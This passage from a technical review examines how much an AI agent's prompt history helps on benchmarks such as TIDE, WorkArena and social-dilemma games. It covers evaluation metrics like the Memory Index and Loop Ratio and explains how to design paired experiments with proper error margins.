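| Reasons before each command | Kept from earlier turns, besides observations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | Commands | 28.5% |
| Yes | Commands | 4.6% |
| Yes | Commands and short replies | 4.8% |
| Yes | Commands, short replies and reasoning | 1.7% |

Notes also helped an agent that didn't reason at the moment of decision. In a test on 400 saved decisions, leaving the earlier replies and reasoning in the prompt cut Qwen3-8B's violations from about 5 per 100 decisions to about 1, and Qwen3.5-9B's from about 10 to about 1. Part of this gain came from acting less often. Qwen3.5-9B made 24 safe moves of log files with notes but no reasoning, compared with 67 when it reasoned without notes.

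Mouseli and Moayedi tested what happens when a note becomes wrong. They selected points in saved episodes where the agent had correctly noted the lock of a file still waiting in the log folder, then created two versions of the next observation. One version included a notice that the background job had switched that file's lock. The rest of the history was the same in both.

The notes prevented errors as long as they were correct. In 75 cases where the note listed a file as locked, Qwen3-8B without reasoning moved the file 19 times when the program had removed its notes and 3 times when it had kept them. In another 75 cases, the note listed the file as unlocked, but the new announcement meant that it was now locked. The outdated notes led to more errors, as the model moved the locked file 10 times without them and 31 times with them.

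Reasoning made both models respond more to the change. The researchers scored this response from −1 to 1, where 1 means the agent always changed its action in the right direction and 0 means no net response. With the notes in the prompt, reasoning raised the score from 0.07 to 0.33 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.11 to 0.31 for Qwen3.5-9B.

Even with reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 21 of the 75 cases. In all 21, the background job had already switched that file's lock earlier in the episode, which suggests that the model confused the new announcement with an old one. Numbering the announcements and stating in the prompt that each was a separate event cut these errors from 26 to 13 in a repeat of the test. This is an easy change for a builder to try before deleting any of the history.

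Observability predicts part of this result. The agent needs the record of lock changes because the current observation doesn't show the locks, and it does better when its notes are correct. But a note can go out of date only if the fact can change after the agent records it. If a mug stays in the sink until the agent moves it, an old note of its location remains reliable. Notes about a shared code repository may go out of date because someone else can edit the files. In a fully observable task, the current observation contains the correct value, so an outdated note is harmful only if the model follows the note instead.

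These experiments used two small models from one developer in a simple environment, and they never removed the observations. If the program had removed them, the notes might have been the agent's only record of the locks and could have mattered much more.

### Facts that the agent has but doesn't use

When Qwen3-8B ran without reasoning, most of its violations weren't failures of memory. Of the 112 that involved log files, 106 were attempts on a file that the prompt described as locked and whose lock hadn't changed since. When Mouseli and Moayedi asked the model about such unchanged locks directly, its answers were almost perfect.

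They also inserted an accurate table of every file's lock and location just before the command in 400 saved prompts. The table lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 49% to 32%, while the model's own reasoning lowered it to 6%. Qwen3.5-9B's rate fell from 40% to 16% with the table and to 4% with reasoning. The models also attempted more moves with the table, so Qwen3-8B made 32 violations, compared with 21 without it. A model given a correct summary of the state can thus still act incorrectly if it doesn't reason about what the state implies.

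When these models reason, their actions follow the reasoning closely. The researchers created pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file started out locked, then swapped the reasoning between them. With the reasoning written for the locked version, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. With the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43. When the reasoning stayed the same, changing the history changed whether the model moved the file in at most two pairs. So the history affected the action almost entirely through the reasoning, and a fact that the reasoning left out was likely to go unused.

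In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for information that models hold internally but don't use. They studied Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B in WebShop and in a five-by-five grid where the agent observes only the four neighbouring cells. For each environment, they trained a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations. The grid probe estimated how far each move would leave the agent from the goal, given the obstacles found so far. The WebShop probe predicted which of two products was better to click, meaning the one with the higher average reward across 40 simulated continuations.

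The probes were often right when the models were wrong. In the grid, the probe ranked the best move first while the model chose a worse one in 34% to 58% of the situations tested. The reverse happened in less than 2%. In WebShop, only the probe was right in 40% to 44% of cases, and only the model was right in 8% to 13%.

A probe can extract information that the model doesn't use in its decision, so the researchers also altered the activations. They learned how activations typically change when the values of the available actions change, then moved them in the direction that favoured the action the probe selected. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate in the grid from 14% to 30% and Qwen2.5-32B's average reward in WebShop from 0.36 to 0.45. Random changes of the same size didn't shift the models' preferences consistently. These results support the view that the activations contained useful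 information that the models weren't acting on, though the probe, not the model, selected the action to favour.

The grid results are not evidence against long histories, because the program keeps a map of all the cells observed so far and prints it at every step, so the model never has to reconstruct the map from a transcript. The agent may instead have had too little history. Qwen2.5-7B went back and forth between the same moves in 81% of its runs. According to Luo and colleagues, the prompt contains the map, the agent's position, the goal and the neighbouring cells, but no list of earlier moves. If the agent steps back and forth without discovering anything new, it receives the same prompt again, which can trap it in a loop like the one in *ORAK*.

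Observability concerns only what the prompt contains, so it doesn't predict whether a model will use a fact. In both studies, the unused facts were in the prompt. A builder who finds that adding history makes no difference should check whether the model acts on the same fact when it appears in the current observation. If the model doesn't, the problem is how it makes decisions, and changing the history window won't fix that.

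### From future rewards to past betrayals

In a game with other players, their strategies are a hidden part of the state, and their past moves are the only evidence of what they will do next. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how the length of this record affects cooperation, testing seven models in four social dilemmas. In these games, a player can gain in the short term by exploiting the others, but everyone does better if all cooperate. In the Public Goods Game, for example, players contribute to a shared pot that grows and is split equally, so each is tempted to leave the contributing to others.

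Copies of the same model played together for up to 500 rounds. The researchers prompted them to maximise their long-term reward and told them that another round was very likely, typically with 99% probability. The researchers varied how many past rounds the players could see, from 0 to 80. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices in five of the 28 combinations of model and game.

| Game and model | 0 rounds | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
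|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Game, GPT-OSS-120B | 3.4 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| Public Goods Game, Llama 4 Scout | 3.8 | 82.6 | 71.3 | 63.1 | 45.8 |
| Traveler's Dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 25.9 | 88.9 | 50.2 | 34.7 | 8.0 |
| Public Goods Game, Llama 3.3 70B | 2.9 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A short history usually helped a lot, because a player that can see the last few moves can return a favour or punish a betrayal. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations, although some declines were small. In the other ten, cooperation stayed above 90% at every history length of two rounds or more.

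One reason may be that old betrayals stay visible longer. Suppose each of two players betrays the other by accident in 1% of its moves. The chance that a record contains at least one betrayal is about 4% for two rounds and about 80% for 80 rounds. If players retaliate whenever they see a betrayal, the longer record gives them far more occasions to retaliate, and each retaliation adds another betrayal to the record.

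Liu and colleagues tested whether cooperation collapsed because of the history's content or its length. In the Trust Game, they kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so length alone can't explain the collapse. But this doesn't prove that the models had misused the real history, because a sensible player should also be more willing to cooperate with someone who appears to have cooperated 78 times.

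The researchers' explanation is that a long record shifts the models' attention from future rewards to past events. They counted words in the models' written reasoning and found that words about cooperation became rarer as the history grew, while words about betrayal and risk stayed about as common. With 80 rounds visible, forward-looking language was also more common in the combinations where cooperation survived.

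To test this explanation, they trained Mistral-7B on forward-looking reasoning from the Public Goods Game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rate rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games, three of which it hadn't trained on. However, 98% of the training examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have simply learned to cooperate regardless of the reasoning. The experiment therefore supports the explanation but doesn't establish it.

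Written reasoning often made the collapse in cooperation worse. In the Trust Game with 80 rounds of history, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time when it answered directly and 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first. Reasoning had helped with running totals and file locks, where it calculates a fact with one correct value. In a social dilemma, the model can instead use it to list the other player's offences and argue for retaliating. But reasoning helped Gemma 3 12B in the Public Goods Game. The model earned the reward for no cooperation at almost every history length when it answered directly, and more when it reasoned.

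This harm occurs in a partially observable setting, where history should help according to the rule. The rule correctly predicts the jump in cooperation from zero rounds to two, but not the later decline. The guarantee for perfect reasoners doesn't rule out the decline, because it covers one agent in a fixed environment. Here, all the players received longer histories at once, so each player's environment changed along with its memory. Even perfect reasoners can end up worse off when everyone has more information, if it changes how they treat each other.

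## How to measure what working memory adds

The basic experiment is to run an agent on the same tasks twice, with and without its past trajectory in the prompt. *TIDE* did this with 17 language models in five environments, comparing agents that had their full history with agents that had only the task description and the current observation.

### From success curves to a Memory Index

*TIDE* scores each arm by its Area Under Variation (AUV), which rewards an agent for solving more tasks and for solving them in fewer steps. Let Pₜ be the share of tasks that the agent has solved within its first t steps, with P₀ = 0. Over a horizon of t_max steps,

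AUV = (1/t_max) × Σ (Pₜ + Pₜ₊₁)/2

where the sum runs from t = 0 to t_max − 1. This is the area under the success curve divided by the length of the horizon. The Memory Index (MI) is the AUV with the full history minus the AUV without it.

Suppose the horizon is four steps and the agent produces these two curves:

| Share of tasks solved after | 0 steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
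| With history | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Without history | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

With history, the AUV is (0.1 + 0.35 + 0.55 + 0.6)/4 = 0.40. Without history, it is (0.1 + 0.25 + 0.3 + 0.35)/4 = 0.25. The MI is therefore 0.15, or 15 on the 100-point scale that *TIDE* uses in its tables.

The AUV is also the average of per-task scores. A task solved at step s scores 1 − (s − ½)/t_max, and an unsolved task scores 0. In the example, a task solved at the first step scores 0.875 and one solved at the fourth scores 0.125. These scores can be used to compare the two arms task by task and to put error bars on the MI.

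The AUV combines success with speed, so it can rank agents differently than the success rate does. In WebShop, gpt-oss-120b bought the right product in 26.2% of tasks and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct in 20.8%, but gpt-oss-120b had the lower AUV, 11.1 compared with 13.7. Similarly, a history that lets an agent solve more tasks but slows it down could have a negative MI. Anyone who reports an MI should report both success rates with it.

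The size of an MI also depends on the horizon, t_max, which *TIDE* sets at roughly the point where the success curves level off: 20 steps for BlocksWorld and Sudoku, 30 for FrozenLake, 60 for ALFWorld and 15 for WebShop. If history let an agent solve every task one step sooner, the MI would be 5 in BlocksWorld but less than 2 in ALFWorld. The AUV also cannot reach 100 in tasks that take several steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved all 100 BlocksWorld problems and scored 75.2, which corresponds to an average of about 5.5 steps per problem.

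### Results for 17 models

Each environment has between 100 and 500 tasks. The table gives the MI for every model, followed by summary figures calculated from *TIDE*'s results. Eleven of the models answer without extended reasoning, and the last six listed reason at length before answering.

| Model | BlocksWorld | FrozenLake | Sudoku | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7.0 | 3.3 | 7.3 | 38.3 | 7.6 |
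| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 15.8 | −0.5 | 14.3 | 48.1 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 12.7 | 12.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35.5 | −1.4 | 12.7 | 46.7 | 16.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 4.7 | −5.5 | −2.4 | 20.6 | 8.7 |
| GLM-4-32B | 30.5 | 5.5 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 14.3 |
| Mistral-7B | −7.7 | −1.5 | −0.6 | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 35.5 | −1.5 | 8.4 | 15.8 | 5.4 |
| Phi-4 | 16.8 | 0.6 | 15.3 | 18.6 | 9.8 |
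| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13.8 | 3.8 | 23.4 | 59.0 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.7 | 1.9 | 11.4 | 58.1 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 15.8 | 4.6 | 12.7 | 40.9 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 9.3 | 2.0 | 23.7 | 50.7 | 12.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | −11.7 | −21.9 | 8.6 | 9.8 | 13.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.0 | 2.4 | 13.7 | 29.0 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.7 | −2.2 | 1.1 | 63.3 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.3 | 1.7 | 8.6 | 62.2 | 26.1 |
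| *Models with a positive MI* | 15 | 10 | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| *Median MI* | 9.3 | 0.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 | 12.1 |
| *AUV without history, lowest to highest* | 3.5–74.9 | 6.1–74.8 | 1.0–58.3 | 0–1.2 | 0–2.9 |

The rule's claim about hidden states holds for every model. In ALFWorld and WebShop, where the current observation hides part of the state, all 34 values are positive. Without their history, the agents almost never succeeded, and 13 of the 17 models had an AUV of exactly zero in ALFWorld.

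The results for visible states are less consistent. In FrozenLake, history made little difference to most models. Seven of the 17 differences are negative, but 16 are within 5.5 points of zero. The exception is Phi-4-reasoning, which has an AUV of 48.8 with its history and 70.7 without it. Including this model lowers the average difference from +0.9 to −0.5.

The other two fully observable environments, BlocksWorld and Sudoku, contradict the simple rule. History helped 15 of 17 models in each, often by more than 10 points. The gains may come from avoiding failed moves or from reusing earlier reasoning. Across all three fully observable environments, 40 of the 51 effects are positive, although *TIDE* emphasises that negative effects are "widely observed" there. Its results support the narrower conclusion that history was of little use in FrozenLake, useful in the other two puzzles, and harmful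 to a few models.

*TIDE* prints no error bars, although its appendix proves that the variance of an AUV shrinks in proportion to the number of tasks. We can estimate a rough margin from its results. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct solved 61% of the FrozenLake tasks with its history and had an AUV of 49.0, so its solved tasks averaged about 0.80 and the rest scored 0. This gives a standard deviation of at least 0.39 per task. With 100 tasks, the 95% margin on the MI would be about 11 points if an agent's results on a task in the two arms were unrelated, and about 8 points if they correlated at 0.5. The model's MI of −0.5 is therefore compatible with moderate benefit or harm. The −21.9 for Phi-4-reasoning and the largest gains in BlocksWorld are too big for this kind of chance variation to explain.

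Results from very weak models are even less informative. Mistral-7B solved one Sudoku in 100 with its history, so its MI of −0.6 may reflect a difference of one or two puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUV of 74.9 in BlocksWorld without its history, which left almost no room for improvement. A small MI can mean that the history was useless, that the agent failed with or without it, or that the agent succeeded with or without it.

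### Windows, loops and recall lag

*TIDE* also varied how many recent steps the prompt included. A window of five steps gave most of the benefit, and longer windows added little. It would be risky to keep only five steps for a given task without testing it first. In *ActMem* (2026), which describes a robot system with a long memory, removing past observations cut the success rate from 52.3% to 17.7%. A short window couldn't replace the full history because the robot needed information from far back in the episode.

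A plateau may also mean either that the older steps contain nothing useful or that the model fails to use what is useful in them. *TIDE* looked for the second problem in ALFWorld by measuring "recall lag", the gap between when the agent last sees an object it needs and when it next uses it. The lags were mostly short in successful episodes, while failed episodes had a long tail of large ones.

*TIDE* interprets this as a failure to reason over long distances in the history. The result fits that explanation, but failed episodes also last longer, which leaves more time for long lags, and an agent that wanders for other reasons will return to objects later. The measure also omits any object that the agent saw and never returned to, which may be the clearest case of forgetting. A researcher could test the explanation directly by inserting harmless extra steps between when the agent sees an object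 and when it needs that object, then checking whether the success rate falls.

Another of *TIDE*'s measures, the Loop Ratio, is the share of an agent's actions wasted on repetition. A cycle is a sequence of actions that brings the environment back to an earlier state, or a single action that changes nothing. If the agent immediately repeats a cycle, the repetition counts as a loop. Suppose an agent takes ten actions and walks into the same wall on four consecutive turns. The first collision is a cycle and the other three are loops, so its Loop Ratio is 30%.

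| Model | BlocksWorld | FrozenLake | Sudoku | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 63.3% | 15.7% | 10.4% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 15.8% | 32.0% | 22.5% | 0.3% | 36.7% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 5.2% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |

Larger models in the same family usually looped less. During loops, the models' choices were less varied, with most of the probability on one action, which *TIDE* describes as overconfidence.

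The Loop Ratio can rule out some explanations of an MI. Phi-4-reasoning lost 21.9 points with its history in FrozenLake, but it spent only 1.4% of its actions in loops, so repetition can't account for the loss. Finding out whether history helps an agent escape from loops would require the ratio in both arms, and *TIDE* gives only one figure for each model and environment. A builder who calculates the ratio should also check how the program detects a repeated state. *TIDE* uses exact text matching in these five environments, so text containing a line that changes every turn, such as a step counter, would hide every loop.

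A builder can calculate AUV and the Loop Ratio from existing logs. *TIDE* did this for agents that operate a desktop computer in the OSWorld benchmark. UI-TARS-72B-DPO had an AUV of 5.3 in episodes with loops and 26.3 in episodes without them, though loops may be more common in harder tasks. Calculating the MI requires new runs without the history, so existing logs aren't enough.

### Several things disappear with the history

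In *TIDE*'s prompt layout, each earlier turn contains the agent's action and written reasoning as well as the observation. Deleting the history therefore also removes the agent's record of which moves failed and any plan it had made. A positive MI shows that some of the deleted information helped, but not which part.

An ablation in *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), a memory benchmark for agents that operate phones, has a more severe version of the same problem. For the agent UI-TARS, the researchers removed the last five turns and also stopped the agent from writing out its reasoning, so either change could explain a difference in performance. Their test of another agent, M3A, is easier to interpret because they removed its memory summaries but kept a basic log of its actions.

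*Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) separates the parts of memory further. In its method, a model attempts a problem over several rounds with feedback on its earlier answers. The researchers removed the last response and the feedback in separate tests, and also varied the number of past rounds in the prompt. Without the last response, final pass rates fell from 80.9% to 79.7% on one model and from 84.5% to 82.5% on the other. Most of the improvement came from the last response and the feedback, while a longer history didn't help consistently.

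MI is also hard to interpret when the baseline is near zero. In ALFWorld, the AUV without history is at most 1.2, so the MI nearly equals the AUV with history. The MI therefore ranks the models by how good they are at ALFWorld and adds little information about their memory. It also doesn't measure how much history they needed. ALFWorld's opening message normally lists the furniture in the room, and if that list is removed with the history, the agent doesn't know where it can go. Moving the list into the task description might recover some of the lost performance, even with the rest of the history still removed.

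The MI also depends on the sampling temperature. *TIDE* ran its models at 0.7, which makes their choices partly random. At temperature zero, an agent without memory could get stuck on a useless move in BlocksWorld, as small models did in the game 2048. This could lower the score without history and raise the MI, even though the history would be no more informative.

### When the prompt changes as well

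A memory experiment usually requires changing the instructions, because an agent can't consult a history it doesn't have. If other parts of the instructions change too, the experiment measures the combined effect of memory and those changes. Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026), in *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, found this problem in their own benchmark, XiangqiBench, and ran another experiment to correct it.

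XiangqiBench contains 119 Chinese chess endgames in which the player with the red pieces can force checkmate. A language model plays red and has to do so against a chess engine. In the "Sighted" setting, every message shows the current board and the legal moves, and the model can use commands to inspect the position or try out a line of moves. In the "Restricted" setting, the model sees the board only at the start and then has to work out the position from the moves. The average success rate across 12 models was 4.15% in the Sighted setting and 1.82% in the Restricted setting, a difference of 2.33 percentage points (95% interval 1.42 to 3.41).

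Hiding the state may not be the only cause of this difference, because the two settings also had different system prompts. The Restricted prompt described the standard opening position, although the first message showed an endgame. Many models evidently followed the prompt. Of the first-turn moves that the program rejected in the Restricted setting, 70.5% would have been legal only from the standard opening, compared with 2.6% in the Sighted setting. Because of a bug, every message in both settings also stated that no king was in check.

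Chai and colleagues then fixed the bug and kept the rules and instructions the same in every condition, except for the paragraphs about observations and commands. They separately varied whether each message showed the board and legal moves and whether the model could use the commands. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 20 positions and GPT-5.5 on 21, with three attempts at each. The table gives the percentage of attempts won.

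| Board and legal moves in every message | Commands available | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 48.3 | 39.7 |
| Yes | No | 33.3 | 25.4 |
| No | Yes | 35.0 | 34.9 |
| No | No | 41.7 | 38.1 |
| *Original Restricted setting, same positions* | | 20.0 | 9.5 |

Removing both features lowered Gemini's result by 6.7 points and GPT-5.5's by only 1.6, and both intervals included zero. In the original Restricted setting, which withheld the same features, the models had won far less often on the same positions. Much of the apparent effect of hiding the board therefore came from the prompt and the faulty feedback. The narrow interval around the original 2.33 points did not reflect this problem, because it measured chance variation and not whether the comparison was fair.

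The combined design also showed that removing the commands lowered each model's score by about 15 points when the messages showed the board, but had no effect when they didn't. An experiment with only two arms couldn't have detected this interaction. The researchers don't try to explain it, since three attempts per position is a small sample.

The models kept their move history in all of these arms, so the experiment measures the value of seeing the board, not of memory. In the arm with neither feature, though, the starting position and the list of moves determine the whole state, and both models did about as well as when they could see everything. An arm without the move history would show how much the models relied on it.

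Chai and colleagues chose positions that each model had won at least once in the Sighted setting, since a position it never wins can't reveal a difference. Some of those wins were lucky. On its 21 positions, GPT-5.5 had won 50.8% of attempts in the original Sighted runs but won only 39.7% in the new arm with both features. Comparing new Restricted runs with the old Sighted ones would have overstated the effect, so the researchers compared only the new arms with each other. Similarly, a builder who selects tasks because the agent once solved them with its history should rerun the agent both with and without history.

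### A better protocol

A more informative experiment uses several arms, each of which adds something different to the task description and current observation.

| Arm | Added to the prompt | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| No history | Nothing | The baseline |
| Windows | The last 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps | How far back the useful information lies |
| Full history | All earlier steps | The usual design |
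| Full history without reasoning | Earlier observations and actions only | The value of the agent's earlier reasoning |
| Written-out state | Every part of the state that the observation omits, but no history | The value of knowing the state |
| Failed actions | A list of actions that failed, and where | The value of not repeating them |
| Full history again | All earlier steps | How much the results vary by chance |

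The written-out state should mark any fact that the agent hasn't yet discovered as unknown, since memory couldn't have supplied it.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of tasks without history and in 60% with it. If it succeeds in 58% with the written-out state and 24% with the list of failed actions, then the history helped mainly by revealing the state, and the builder can probably replace it with a short status report. If it instead succeeds in 24% with the state and 58% with the list, the observation already shows enough of the state, and the agent needs only a record of what hasn't worked. Running these comparisons in BlocksWorld and Sudoku would help explain why history improved results there.

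If neither short replacement works, the agent may need its earlier reasoning, or it may be bad at using the replacement. Showing the agent both the full history and the written-out state would help distinguish these cases.

This kind of experiment is easier if the program builds every prompt from separate parts. *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that plays the card game Slay the Spire 2. At each decision, the program assembles a new prompt from five slots: fixed instructions, the current situation and legal actions, game rules, summaries of earlier games, and strategic advice. It never appends the raw transcript, so the researchers can switch off one slot without changing the others. The summaries and advice are longer-lived memory because they come from earlier games, but the same design would work for material from the current episode.

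In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) developed further controls for conversations in which a user reveals a task over several turns. They replaced all of a model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its final answer again. This separates the effect of the model's own words from that of the information it received. Over 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, but scores rose by 0.223 in function-calling tasks and fell by 0.133 in programming tasks.

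To check whether the shorter prompt caused the gain, they repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. On 264 conversations, the short replacements raised the average by 0.069 and the long ones by 0.068. The shorter prompt therefore doesn't seem to explain the gain, although matching word counts doesn't exactly match token counts.

They also compared edited conversations with reruns of unedited ones. This control matters whenever researchers start from failures, because some failed tasks will succeed on a second attempt even when nothing is changed. In 40 selected conversations with Qwen3-14B, replacing one earlier reply at a time raised the average score by 0.085 more than rerunning the conversations unedited did.

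### Paired comparisons and chance

Both arms should use the same tasks, so that their scores can be compared task by task. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out the calculation. For each task i, let Dᵢ be the score in one arm minus the score in the other. The estimated effect is the average of the Dᵢ over N tasks, and its standard error is σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the Dᵢ.

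Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks in each arm. It solves 12 of them only with its history and 8 only without it. In the other 80, the result is the same in both arms. The estimated benefit of history is +4 percentage points. Each Dᵢ is 1, 0 or −1, so

σ² = 0.20 − 0.04² ≈ 0.198

The standard error is √(0.198/100) ≈ 0.045. The 95% interval is 4 ± 8.7 points, or about −5 to +13, so the experiment can't show whether history helps or harms this agent.

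Pairing still makes the result more precise. If the agent solved 48 tasks in both arms, with success rates of 60% and 56%, treating the arms as two unrelated sets of tasks would give an interval of about −10 to +18 percentage points for the difference.

If the true benefit is 4 points and the two arms still get different results on about a fifth of tasks, the experiment needs about 970 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. Many agent studies are much smaller. Cheng and colleagues played ten games in each condition and won three without the strategic advice and six with it. They note that this difference isn't decisive, with a p-value of about 0.37. *CheeseBench* (2026), which tests models on tasks from rodent experiments, found that shorter histories tended to give better results. But it used only 15 trials per environment in each condition, so a success rate near 50% has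 a margin of error of about 25 points.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* reports results for a larger sample of 1,924 conversations, each with an outcome of success or failure. Replacing the model's earlier replies turned 303 failures into successes and 195 successes into failures. The same calculation gives a benefit of 5.6 points, with an interval of about 3 to 8. The true interval is probably somewhat wider because the five models worked on the same tasks. With this larger sample, the net effect is clearly positive, although the model needed its earlier replies in many conversations.

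An agent's results can also differ between identical runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs by coding agents on a benchmark of 500 software problems. An agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used, and setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that their analysis implies detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of the benchmark, and a 1-point improvement about 36. Variation can be larger in smaller tests with weaker models. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), three identical passes by one agent that diagnoses system failures scored 62%, 69% and 76%.

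Repeating each task several times reduces this variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that the noise from a model's varying answers is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. The arm that repeats the full-history condition measures the noise from varying answers directly. If the two identical arms disagreed on 16 of the 100 tasks in the example, most of the 20 disagreements between the arms with and without history would be due to chance. Running each task five times in each arm would then shrink the margin of error from 8.7 points to about 5.

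For AUV, a builder can calculate the interval by resampling. A program draws 100 tasks at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keeps all the runs of each task from both arms together. It calculates the MI for this sample and repeats the process 10,000 times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. The program has to resample whole tasks, because runs of the same task are not independent.

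A builder who wants to delete the history often needs evidence that deleting it does no harm, and an interval that includes zero isn't enough. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a better method, an equivalence test. Before the experiment, the builder decides how large a loss would be acceptable, such as 3 points. The whole interval must then lie within 3 points of zero. If the two arms disagree on a fifth of tasks, this takes at least 850 tasks with one run each, even if the history makes no difference.

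## What happens to benchmark results as history grows

An experiment that compares only no history with full history can miss a better amount in between, so several research groups have also tested intermediate amounts. In most of their experiments, the first few steps of history bring most of the gain, as *TIDE* also found. The effect of adding more steps varies by task and model, and few of the experiments are large enough to identify the best number.

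### Office tasks on the web

*Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) varied the history given to an agent on WorkArena L1, a set of 330 office tasks such as filling in a form, sorting a list or ordering an item. The agent reads each web page as an accessibility tree, a compact text that lists mainly the elements a user can interact with. Besides the current page, the prompt contained either no past pages, the last four or the last nine. Another condition covered nine past steps but included only the characters that had changed from one page to the next. Episodes ended after 15 steps. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

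| Model and amount of reasoning | No past pages | Four | Nine | Nine, changes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high | 55.8 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| GPT-5.1, low | 49.1 | 53.0 | 50.9 | 53.3 |
| o3-mini, high | 39.7 | 43.0 | 43.3 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large budget | 45.5 | 48.2 | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, small budget | 28.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 33.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high | 46.7 | 49.1 | 48.5 | 46.4 |
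| gpt-oss-120b, low | 33.6 | 37.6 | 40.0 | 39.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high | 46.4 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 49.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 20.0 | 23.9 | 23.9 | 24.2 |
| *Average* | 40.6 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 44.3 |

Enomoto and colleagues report no error bars. If two conditions give different results on a fifth of the tasks, the 95% margin on their difference is about 5 points, so most of the individual gains could be due to chance. But all nine rows improved with four past pages, which would happen about once in 500 times if history made no difference. Going from four pages to nine added 0.4 points on average, too little to distinguish from zero.

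WorkArena and ALFWorld are both classified as partially observable. Without any history, GPT-5.1 still solved more than half of the WorkArena tasks, while agents in ALFWorld almost never succeeded. This is probably because WorkArena's office pages display much of the agent's progress. A half-completed form shows which fields the agent has filled in, and a sorted list shows its order. The label "partially observable" is therefore a reason to expect that history will help, but it doesn't indicate how much.

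History may have helped here mainly by preventing repetition. Enomoto and colleagues measured how often an agent exactly repeated its previous action. Settings with less repetition had higher success rates, and adding past pages tended to reduce repetition, especially for models that reasoned little. This is a correlation across settings, but it resembles the results from 2048, where memory stopped weak models from repeating dead moves.

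The version with only the changes did about as well as the full pages with much shorter prompts. For GPT-5.1, the average prompt had 6,720 tokens without history, 39,011 with nine full pages and 13,670 with nine sets of changes. Most of a page stays the same from one step to the next, so full copies repeat a lot of text. A list of changes also shows the effect of each action clearly, since a click that did nothing leaves an empty list. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash with a small reasoning budget, which gained 10.9 points from full pages but only 4.8 from changes.

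Episodes are limited to 15 steps, so nine past pages cover most of an episode. The experiment therefore can't show how a history of fifty or a hundred pages would affect the results.

### Puzzles and robot arms in pictures

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-235B and GLM-4.5V on four *VisGym* tasks, with prompts containing only the current turn, the last two turns, the last four, or all of them. On average, performance improved as the history grew to about four turns, then fell with the full history.

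The four-turn window and the full history produce identical prompts in episodes of four turns or fewer, so any real drop between them must come from longer episodes. The suite limits episodes to 20 or 30 steps, depending on the task and difficulty, so a few dozen images were apparently enough to lower performance.

| Task | Observability | Dynamics | Exceptional results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze 2D | Full | Known | Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with longer history |
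| Sliding Block | Full | Known | Gemini 2.5 Pro got worse with longer history |
| Matchstick Rotation | Full | Unknown | GPT-5 improved with longer history |
| Fetch Reach, in which a robot arm moves to a target | Partial | Unknown | None singled out |

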